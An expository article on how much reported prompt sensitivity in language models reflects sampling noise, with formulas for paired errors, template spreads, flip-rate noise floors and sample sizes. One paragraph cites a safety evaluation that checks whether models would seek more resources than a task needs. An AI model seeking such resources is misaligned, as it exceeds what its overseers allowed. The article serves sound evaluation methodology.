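# How much of the reported prompt sensitivity of language models is sampling noise

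## What prompt sensitivity is and where chance enters its measurement

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a language model's answers or accuracy that comes from rewording or reformatting its prompt while the task stays the same. Researchers have reported a great deal of it. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had a model sort short passages by whether the stereotype in them concerned gender, profession, race or religion. The model sorted 4.3% of the passages correctly when the prompt contained the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% when the same instruction and passages were used without the two colons.

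Chance does not produce a 78-point gap on a test of any reasonable size, and the lower score is itself odd, since blind guessing among four labels gets about a quarter right. But most reported gaps are smaller. On another task from the same study, accuracy went from 37.2% to 44.1% when the only change was from "Passage" and "Answer" to "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER". Perhaps the capital letters caused the increase, or perhaps two equally good prompts would differ by about seven points anyway. How large a gap chance would produce depends on how many passages each score is based on and how many other pairs of formats the researchers compared.

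### How a model's answers become a score

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, passes these through its layers, and at the last position computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (Liu and Chu, 2026, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*). It then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. Since every character of the prompt enters the calculation, deleting a colon will nearly always shift the probabilities at least slightly.

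The choice of token can be random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random it is. The higher the temperature, the more likely the software is to pick an improbable token. At zero it always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*, and in principle the same prompt then gives the same answer every time. In practice hardware can still introduce differences, which *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* includes among several sources of variability. One answer to one prompt is a *run*, and sending the identical prompt again produces another run.

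Greedy decoding leaves a model's uncertainty about its answer unchanged. If the model gives option B a probability of 55% and option C 45%, greedy decoding returns B every time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that this hides variation that sampling would show. Greedy decoding can also change the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to one across questions. Sampling gives an expected accuracy of 67%, while greedy decoding gives 75% because the model then gets every question with a better than even chance right and all the others wrong.

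A benchmark is a set of such questions, or *items*. The tester inserts every item into a *template*, a particular wording or format of the prompt, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share of right answers as the accuracy. The tester also chooses how to mark the answers, and Sclar and colleagues used two common methods. Exact prefix matching compares the beginning of the generated text with the expected answer. Probability ranking generates no text and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability among the valid ones. The figures above come from probability ranking. Under prefix matching, the stereotype task gave the opposite result, with an accuracy of 61.2% for the version with colons and 33.2% for the version without.

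### What the published claims are about

The most familiar claims concern accuracy gaps between templates, usually measured by the *spread*, the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a set of templates. Sclar and colleagues reported a much-cited spread of 76 points. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried thirty characters on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?".

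Other studies count individual answers that change. The *flip rate* is the share of items whose answer differs between two prompts or two runs. The *discordance rate* is the share of items that the model gets right under one of two templates and wrong under the other, so it excludes changes from one wrong option to another. Either rate can be high while accuracy barely changes, because items that go from right to wrong can cancel items that go from wrong to right. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, cites a finding by Oh and Demberg that trivial variations can make models change their answers over 70% of the time. Such figures need context, including the number of templates compared. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), people graded answers to 50 items from each of six benchmarks under 12 templates, and 73% of the items received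 the same grade under all 12. The other 27% include any item whose grade differed under just one template, so the share would have been lower with two templates.

A third kind of claim assigns wording a share of the total variance. If every item is marked 1 or 0 under every template, some of the variation among marks lies between items, because some are harder, and some lies within an item, because its mark changes from template to template. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the prompt can account for up to half of the variance for a given model. Messing's figure for MMLU is 2.7%, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% over four wordings. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because *Brittlebench* divides up the variation among single marks, and its edits include typos and stray padding characters, while Messing divides up the uncertainty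 of an average score. Even within one study, the share depends on the quantity measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas.

### How a gap can arise without an effect of wording

**Too few items.** A test set is a finite sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and the resulting error is called *item sampling error*. Statisticians express its size as a *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would have with unlimited data. This error can affect a comparison of templates even though both usually receive the same items. If rewording changed no answers, two templates under greedy decoding would score the same on any set of items. But rewording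 tends to change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even if the two kinds of change are equally common among all possible questions, they will rarely balance in a sample of a hundred, and the imbalance appears as a gap between the templates' scores. A *paired comparison*, which compares the templates item by item on the same items, removes chance effects that both share, such as an unusually hard set of questions, but it doesn't remove this imbalance.

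At any temperature above zero, answers to an identical prompt vary, which is called *run-to-run variation*. A tester who runs each of two templates only once will therefore see differences that would also have appeared between two runs of the same template. The amount of change when the prompt stays the same is the *noise floor*, and a study has to measure it before attributing any larger change to wording. The noise floor can be high. In another of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from zero to one across items, run-to-run variation accounts for two thirds of the variance of a score based on one answer per item. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller found that repeated sampling of the same model accounted for between 10% and 34% of the variance in their creative tasks, and they caution against single-sample evaluations for that reason. Romanou and colleagues ran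 each prompt once, so they acknowledge that they cannot separate randomness from wording in their figures, and they call wording's share an upper bound wherever generation is random.

More runs do not make up for too few items, because a score that is the same on every run can still be a poor guide to performance on new questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that re-running a model on a fixed set of questions cannot reveal the error that comes from the choice of questions.

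Chance also affects the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst templates' accuracies. Even if thirty templates are equally good, their measured accuracies will differ, and the spread will be much larger than the gap between two templates picked at random. It also grows as more templates are tested. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks, so they treat the spread over 10 formats as a lower bound. That would be correct if each accuracy were exact, but when accuracies are noisy, picking the extremes also picks out the largest errors, so the measured spread can exceed the true one.

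Even without noise, a spread can mislead when one outlier produces most of it. Over the thirty characters that Su and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, mean accuracy was 69.30% and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, was 8.80 points. The score with "?" was about four standard deviations below the mean and accounts for more than half of the variance, so the 45.6-point gap mostly reflects the effect of that one character.

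### Explanations that are not noise

Two other problems can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity, and neither goes away with more items or more runs. One is a scorer that misses correct answers. If a template leads the model to write "the second option" but the scorer accepts only "B", measured accuracy falls even though the model has answered as well as before.

The other is an edit that changes the task. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists, as an example of prompt hypersensitivity, models that fail a false-belief test after someone replaces an opaque container in the story with a transparent one. The test asks what a character wrongly believes is inside the container, so the right answer changes if the character can see in. A model that fails the new version has shown a weakness, but not sensitivity to wording, because the question itself is different.

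Other cases are harder to classify. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compares two nearly identical prompts for choosing genes from a table of results, one stressing statistical significance and the other effect size. The selections differed, but each prompt gave highly stable output over repeated runs, so run-to-run variation is not a plausible explanation. However, the paper acknowledges that the prompts arguably set different tasks. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) traces a significant part of reported sensitivity to prompts with minimal instructions. When a prompt barely describes what to do, each rewording can imply a different task.

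Researchers also disagree about which edits leave the task unchanged. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if it neither changes the correct answer nor removes information needed to find it, so added personas or emotional phrases can qualify. Messing also wants the answer format and the amount of reasoning held constant, which would exclude some of the templates of Hua and colleagues, who switch between lettered and numbered options. When a study tests a meaningful edit, such as a change in a patient's sex in a medical question, the useful control is a *paraphrase baseline*, in which the researcher makes a harmless rewording of the same prompt and compares its effect with that of the meaningful edit.

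### These items, new items, or the probabilities

Studies of prompt sensitivity often conflate three questions: whether the answers differed on these items, whether accuracy would differ on new items of the same kind, and whether the model's answer probabilities changed. A small example shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, with no randomness in the answers. If we replace the two models with two prompt templates, the results might divide as follows.

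| | Right under template B | Wrong under template B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under template A | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong under template A | 12 | 38 |

Twenty-two of the 100 items changed between right and wrong, a discordance rate of 22%, and template B scored two points higher. With greedy decoding, a repeat of the test should give the same table. The wording therefore affected individual answers, but the table gives no reason to expect B to be more accurate on new items. Of the 22 items on which the templates disagree, 12 favor B and 10 favor A, and a fair coin tossed 22 times splits at least that unevenly about 83% of the time.

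*New Report*, a February 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is only occasionally the quantity that matters; Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public. A claim that a model does better with one format than with another is normally about questions beyond those in the test.

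Scoring answers as right or wrong is a crude way to detect whether a change of prompt altered the model's answer probabilities. Under greedy decoding on a true/false item, a fall in the probability of the correct answer from 51% to 49% turns a right answer into a wrong one, but a fall from 95% to 55% doesn't change the answer. Sampling one answer from each prompt is no better, because the two answers can differ by chance even when the probabilities are the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose drawing many answers from both prompts and checking whether answers from different prompts resemble each other less than answers from the same prompt do. They then shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to measure how large a difference arises by chance.

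Liu and Chu analyze the model's internal scores instead of sampling answers. In nine of their eleven models, all of them small, the template explained more of the variation in the correct token's score than the question did. The difference in models may explain part of the gap between this result and Messing's 2.7%. But a template can also have a large effect on the scores and little or no effect on accuracy. If it raises the scores of all four answer letters by the same amount, the correct letter's score changes but the highest-scoring letter stays the same.

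## Calculating how large a swing chance alone would produce

If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, its score on another 100 items from the same source would probably differ by a few points. The standard error says how many:

standard error of an accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's accuracy is p, each item's mark is a 1 or a 0 with variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides that variance by n, so the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is 4.0 points on 100 items, 1.3 points on 1,000, and 0.34 points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a score of 80% on 100 items is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%.

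Suppose two templates each score about 80%, on two different sets of 100 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 4 points. To get the standard error of the gap between them, we square the two errors, add them and take the square root, which gives 5.7 points. This figure is too high for most prompt studies, because they use the same items for every template.

### Two templates on the same items

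To compare templates item by item, write +1 for each item that only template A gets right, −1 for each that only template B gets right, and 0 for all the others. The average of these numbers is the accuracy gap. If the templates are equally accurate, the numbers average zero over all possible items, so their variance is just the average of their squares. The square is 1 for a discordant item and 0 for any other. The variance therefore equals the discordance rate d, and

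standard error of a gap = √(d/n)

When the templates differ in accuracy, the exact variance is d minus the square of the gap, as Wang shows, but the correction rarely matters. In the earlier example of 100 true/false questions, the two templates disagreed on 22 items and their scores differed by two points, so d is 0.22 and the squared gap is only 0.0004. The standard error is √(0.22/100), or 4.7 points, and the observed gap is less than half of that. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would have given a standard error of 7.1 points.

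Testing two templates on the same items reduces the noise in the difference between their scores, because most items are easy under both templates or hard under both, so an unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores. If two templates each had 80% accuracy and their correct answers were independent, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) = 32% of items. The standard error √(d/n) would then be 5.7 points on 100 items, the same as for separate sets. If they disagreed on only 8% of items, it would be 2.8 points.

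So the precision of a paired comparison depends on how often the two conditions disagree, and only indirectly on how hard the test is. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models before and after compression. A larger gap can therefore be weaker evidence than a smaller one. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, some pairs of methods disagreed on 2.5% to 7.5% of items. A 3.0-point effect in those comparisons was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point effect in comparisons with the same number of items but more disagreement.

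Miller describes the saving in terms of covariance: the variance of a gap is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is positive as long as the two conditions roughly agree on which questions are hard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the size of the saving on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. An unpaired calculation called for 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, at the median. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired calculation to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula explicitly assumes pairing.)

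Papers often leave out the discordance rate, so an auditor has to guess it. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, is that the variance of the gap between two models, each answering once, is close to p(1 − p). That puts d at about 16% for an accuracy of 80% and at 25% for an accuracy of 50%. Wang found more disagreement on multiple-choice tests when accuracy was near chance, closer to the 2p(1 − p) expected if the answers were independent. Two templates for one model may well disagree less than two different models do, so the rule gives only a plausible value. It is safer to try several values of d and see whether the conclusion changes.

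### The part from items and the part from runs

When a model answers each item once at a temperature above zero, √(d/n) covers item sampling error and run-to-run variation together. Wang separates them:

variance of a gap = (item part + run part)/n

The item part is the variance across items of the difference between the two templates' chances of a correct answer. Averaging scores over R runs per item under each template divides the run part by R but leaves the item part unchanged.

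If two templates give the same model identical answer probabilities on every item, the item part is zero. All disagreement between them is then run-to-run variation, which enough runs will remove. Under greedy decoding, the run part is zero, at least in principle, and every discordant item counts toward the item part, so only more items will help, not more runs.

Wang's measurements show how much averaging can reduce noise, although they compare models and not templates. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the gap between two models with about 50% accuracy is 6 points if the analysis ignores pairing, 4 points with pairing, and between 1 and 2 points with both pairing and averaging over many answers. By convention, researchers call a gap *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which in practice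 means a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. Pairing and averaging together therefore reduce the gap needed for significance on HumanEval from about 12 points to between 2 and 4.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from runs was typically more than twice the standard error from items. The difference is larger on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks. Wang lists a standard error there of 2.2 points for one model's score and 1.9 points for a paired gap. The item part of the paired error alone would be 0.22 points. Because the parts add as squares, the run part is nearly the whole 1.9 points, and averaging ten runs per task would reduce the error of the gap to about 0.6. On the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the paired error is 1.5 points, and the item part alone would be 0.25.

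Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because the noise tends to move from the runs to the items. In the earlier example of chances spread evenly from zero to one, the variance of a single mark is 1/4, with 1/12 from items and 1/6 from runs. On true/false questions, greedy decoding removes the run part but triples the item part to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Wang saw the same pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the item part made up most of the variance at a temperature of 0.2 and the run part made up most of it at 0.8, with similar totals.

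### The spread over many templates

The gap between the best and the worst of many templates needs a different calculation, because someone picked those two templates after seeing the scores. Assume that K templates are equally good, meaning equally accurate over all the items that someone could have asked. The part of the error that all of them share cancels out of every gap, and each template's own error remains. A gap contains two such errors, so if its variance is d/n, each of them has a variance of d/(2n). This gives

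expected spread ≈ c(K) × √(d/(2n))

where c(K) is the average distance between the highest and lowest of K independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Quality engineers have used this constant for decades to monitor production lines, so there are good tables of it. Park and Wang (2022), in *Factors for Constructing Control Limits in the rQCC package*, derive it as an integral:

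c(K) = 2 ∫₀^∞ {1 − Φ(z)^K − [1 − Φ(z)]^K} dz

Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below z. A table in Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)* lists c(2) = 1.128 and c(10) = 3.078. For larger K, *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives an approximation that works up to K = 1,000, from which c(240) ≈ 5.6.

For 10 templates tested on 1,000 items, with an average discordance rate (d) of 0.2 between pairs of templates, each template's own error is √(0.2/2,000), or 1.0 point, and the expected spread is 3.1 points. If d is 0.5, the rate expected for two templates with 50% accuracy whose right answers are unrelated, the expected spread is 4.9 points. For 240 templates tested on 100 items, each template's own error is 3.2 points at d = 0.2 and 5.0 points at d = 0.5, and the expected spreads are 18 and 28 points.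 Published studies have used sizes like these. The table shows a few other combinations.

| Templates | Items | Expected spread, d = 0.2 | Expected spread, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 240 | 1,000 | 5.6 points | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.7 points | 15.4 points |
| 240 | 100 | 17.7 points | 28.0 points |

The expected spread depends more on the number of items than on the number of templates. Increasing the templates from 10 to 240 less than doubles the spread, while cutting the items from 1,000 to 100 more than triples it.

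These are averages, and a single study can land above or below them. With 10 templates, 1,000 items and d = 0.2, the spread has a mean of 3.1 points and a standard deviation of about 0.8. Chance produces a spread above roughly 4.5 points in one study out of twenty, so 4.5 is the appropriate threshold for significance. The ordinary paired test is wrong here because it assumes that the researcher chose the two templates in advance. Its threshold is only 1.96 × √(0.2/1,000), or 2.8 points. Ten equally good templates have a larger spread than that on average, so testing the best against the worst this way will usually produce a "significant" result even when wording has no effect.

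The remedy is to correct for all the pairwise comparisons that the ranking implies, which number 45 for ten templates. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a software library for such tests, applied a correction of this kind to a published table of nine models' MMLU scores, which form 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant. The test had to be unpaired because only total scores were available. A paired test on the individual answers would probably have separated more of the neighbors.

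The spread formula also assumes that every pair of templates disagrees about equally often. If eight of ten templates are near-copies that rarely disagree, they behave almost like one template, and the expected spread is smaller than the formula gives for ten. Averaging d over all pairs partly corrects for this.

### Subtracting the noise from the variance

A spread depends on two templates out of the whole set. The variance of the accuracies uses all of them, and it has the advantage that noise adds to it in a simple way:

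observed variance = true variance + d/(2n)

We estimate the true variance, which is the variance that would remain with unlimited items, by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. Suppose that ten templates, tested on 1,000 items, have accuracies with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and that d is 0.2. The observed variance is 4.0 squared points, and the noise variance is 0.2/2,000 = 0.0001, or 1.0 squared points. That leaves 3.0, so the templates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Noise accounts for a quarter of the observed variance, but removing it lowers the standard deviation by only 0.3 points.

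With 200 items and everything else unchanged, the noise would contribute 5.0, more than the whole observed variance, and the subtraction would give −1.0. This result means that the accuracies differ no more than those of ten equally good templates would. Because a variance cannot be negative, the usual practice is to report zero. That zero is still an estimate, and the templates' true accuracies could easily differ by a point or so.

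The observed variance is imprecise when there are few templates. Ten equally good templates with a noise of 1.0 point each would have an observed standard deviation between about 0.5 and 1.5 points in 95% of studies. Cochran's Q, a standard test, accounts for this. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, applies it to three prompts for classifying the documents. Q equals (K − 1) times the observed variance divided by the noise variance. In the example with 1,000 items, it is 9 × 4.0/1.0 = 36. Chance alone would give a Q of about 9 on average and more than 17 only one time in twenty, so these ten templates do differ.

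A study that averages over a few runs needs the same subtraction to estimate the item part. Two conditions with identical chances of success on every item will still show different averages after five runs each, and a naive calculation counts those differences as real. Wang tested this on MATH500 by comparing results from five answers per question with results from the full thousand. Without the correction, the estimated variance of the item part was off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error, because each one adds the same bias.

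### Flip rates for yes/no answers

Flip rates need their own noise calculation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some item with probability p₁ under one prompt and p₂ under another. Two independent runs, one from each prompt, differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no" or the other way round:

flip rate between the prompts = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Two runs of the same prompt also differ sometimes, with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) for the first prompt and 2p₂(1 − p₂) for the second. The average of these two rates is the noise floor. If we subtract it from the flip rate between the prompts, nearly everything cancels and what remains is a square:

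flip rate between the prompts = average flip rate of each prompt against itself + (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.7, switching prompts flips the answer 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the time. Resampling the first prompt flips the answer 18% of the time and resampling the second flips it 42% of the time, for an average of 30%. Sampling noise therefore accounts for 30 of the 34 points, and the change of prompt accounts for the other 4.

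The new wording lowered the probability of "yes" by 20 points. Reporting that 34% of answers changed overstates this effect, because most of those flips would have happened anyway. The excess of 4 points makes the effect look negligible, because it is the square of the shift (0.2² = 0.04). Taking the square root of the excess recovers the size of the shift. For a whole test set, the average excess is the average of the squared shifts, and its square root is a typical shift in which large shifts count for more.

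Both prompts need repeated runs because their noise floors can differ. A researcher who measured the noise floor only on the first prompt would compare the 34% flip rate between prompts with 18% and attribute the 16-point difference to wording. Measuring only the second prompt, with its noise floor of 42%, would lead the researcher to conclude that changing the prompt made the answers more stable.

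A small excess is also hard to measure. Suppose 100 items all have these probabilities, and a researcher estimates the three flip rates from separate pairs of runs. The standard error of the excess is then nearly 6 points, so an excess of 4 points can't be distinguished from noise. Comparing the share of "yes" answers works much better, because the share falls by 20 points with a standard error of about 5.5. That comparison fails if the new wording pushes some items toward "yes" and others toward "no", because the shifts then cancel. The main reason to measure flips is that the excess depends on the squared shifts, which don't cancel.

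If each prompt has several runs, comparing every pair of runs can give more precise estimates. These pairs must not include a run paired with itself, because a run always agrees with itself and including it would make the noise floor too low. Wang's formulas for comparing a model with itself are designed to avoid this mistake.

With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in probability over all the options, which reduces to (p₁ − p₂)² for two options. The calculation also works when answers are marked right or wrong, and the flip rate is then the discordance rate. Under greedy decoding, each answer's probability is effectively 0 or 1, so the noise floor is zero and every flip counts as an effect of the prompt, even if the prompt changed the model's underlying probabilities only slightly.

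### Where the formulas break down

All the error formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that an average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is less reliable with few marks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained it. With 100 items, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did worse. The intervals were too narrow, which makes chance differences look real.

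The standard formula is less reliable when accuracy is near 0 or 1. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is also zero, even though the model could still get other items wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%, or a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all accuracies are equally likely. Both are easy to compute and agree with the standard formula on large tests, so there is little reason not to use them.

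In a paired comparison, only the discordant items count. A test with 100 items and a discordance rate of 5% has only five of them. Even if all five favor the same template, a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided 6% of the time, so no possible result would be significant at the 5% level. McNemar's exact test does this calculation, and Chandrahas's library switches to it below 25 discordant items. Using the exact test occasionally matters with many items too. Kotawala cites a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The bell-curve approximation gives a probability of 4.9% and the exact test gives 5.4%, both of which are weak evidence of a real difference.

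Related questions can also make chance swings larger, and this can affect a large test as much as a small one. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller compared the ordinary standard error with a *clustered* one, which allows for such dependence, on three tests. For DROP, with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 against 0.44, about three times as large, so those questions carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test.

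Those ratios apply to single scores. When two templates are compared, grouping matters if a template helps or hurts whole groups of questions at a time. To account for this, we add up the +1s and −1s within each group, square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. (This is Miller's formula for two equally accurate conditions.) Suppose 100 questions come from 20 passages, with five questions each, and 20 of the questions are discordant. If the discordant questions are scattered one to a passage, the error is √20/100, or 4.5 points. If they make up four whole passages, two favoring each template, the error is √(4 × 25)/100, or 10 points. Kotawala found that grouping can change conclusions on a real leaderboard. When the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were treated as groups, the number of pairs of neighboring models that the test could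 not reliably separate rose from four to six, out of nine.

Clustered standard errors are accurate only when there are many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were also too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage throughout.

### What a small test cannot rule out

A gap that is not significant may still be real. The smallest gap that a test will find significant at least 80% of the time is its *minimum detectable effect*:

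minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At d = 0.2, the minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points with 1,000 items and 12.5 points with 100. If one template really is five points better than another, a comparison on 100 items will miss the difference about 80% of the time. A paper that finds no difference in such a comparison therefore has very little evidence that the model is robust to wording. Effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still be detected, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* notes, but the chance of finding one is below 80%, and it drops below one half when the effect is smaller than about 70% of that minimum.

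Rearranged, the formula gives the number of items needed as 7.85 × d divided by the square of the gap. Detecting a three-point gap at d = 0.2 takes about 1,740 items. In a similar example without run-to-run variation, Miller arrives at 969 items and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. That calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the gap. A correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores halves the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, so about 727 items would be enough. The advice is still sensible, because real comparisons with one answer per item also have run-to-run variation, which increases the number of items needed.

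*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* tested the same three prompts on the same models with two sets of documents. It could measure differences between prompts to within about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents, but only to within 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001, so a one-point effect of wording would be detectable only in the larger set. Very small tests can detect only extreme differences. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses 50 pairs of prompts to check whether a model refuses requests about one group more often than about another. Its power calculation shows that detecting even a three-to-one imbalance in refusals takes about 30 discordant pairs, so the model would have to refuse one prompt and answer the other in 60% of the pairs.

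To show that two templates are equally good, a study has to set a margin in advance and show that the gap lies within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* applies this method, equivalence testing, to compressed models. The usual criterion is that a 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie inside the margin. If two templates have exactly equal accuracy and d = 0.2, a study with a two-point margin needs about 4,300 items to have an 80% chance of meeting this criterion.

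## Repeating the same prompt to measure run-to-run variation

A tester can measure how often a model's answers change between runs by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Most studies of prompt sensitivity omit this control, although it takes no more compute than testing a few extra templates.

### Setting up the control

The tester runs every item several times under each template. The repeats need the same items, temperature, length limit and scorer as the comparison between templates, because each of these affects how much results vary from run to run. Repeats at temperature zero would underestimate the noise in a comparison at 0.7. Alternating between the templates is also safer than finishing one before starting the other, in case the provider changes something in the meantime.

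At temperatures above zero, the repeats need different random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random choices. Repeating a prompt with the same seed tends to reproduce the same answer, which makes the noise floor look like zero. Using one seed for both templates doesn't cancel out their sampling noise either. A new wording shifts the token probabilities, so the same random number can pick a different token, and the two answers diverge from there. Wang similarly calls fixing the seed brittle because it only works on the exact same model.

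*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether further training has made a model less safe. As a control, which Kaplan calls a null test, 40 versions of two small models answered every question twice. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources than its task needs, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 points between the two samples. Only 2 of the 40 confidence intervals for this difference excluded zero, the number of false alarms expected at the 5% level. Another language model scored the answers, which could have added noise, but it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice.

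Repeating the same prompt is as important a control for claims about changed answers as for claims about accuracy. Kaplan cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of repeated questions and GPT-4 to 7.0%. If rewording changed 10% of GPT-4's answers on such questions, most of those changes would have happened without it. *Compared to What?* (2026) likewise says that the effect of a targeted edit should exceed the effect of resampling the unchanged prompt.

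How many repeats are enough depends on how the tester uses them. The obvious method is to take the standard deviation of the total scores, but with few runs this is very imprecise. After five runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and after ten runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times. Wang recommends using the marks on individual items. If f is the share of items whose mark changes between two runs of the same prompt, then

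run-to-run standard deviation of a score = √(f/(2n))

If 100 of 1,000 marks change between two runs, f is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. Two runs are enough here because the estimate draws on 1,000 items, but the formula assumes that chance affects each item independently.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for each token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and all later text then builds on a different token.

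*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation mainly to the way servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect a user's answer. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which can finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave identical results down to the last bit.

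The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. After the lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were the same. The rewritten routines were slower, taking 42 seconds on a test workload that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method.

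A model's wording can vary between runs while its answer stays the same. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o's text varied across the ten runs on every item, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of items. On college mathematics, it did so on only half of the items. Longer outputs were less stable, as expected if each additional token is another chance for the runs to diverge.

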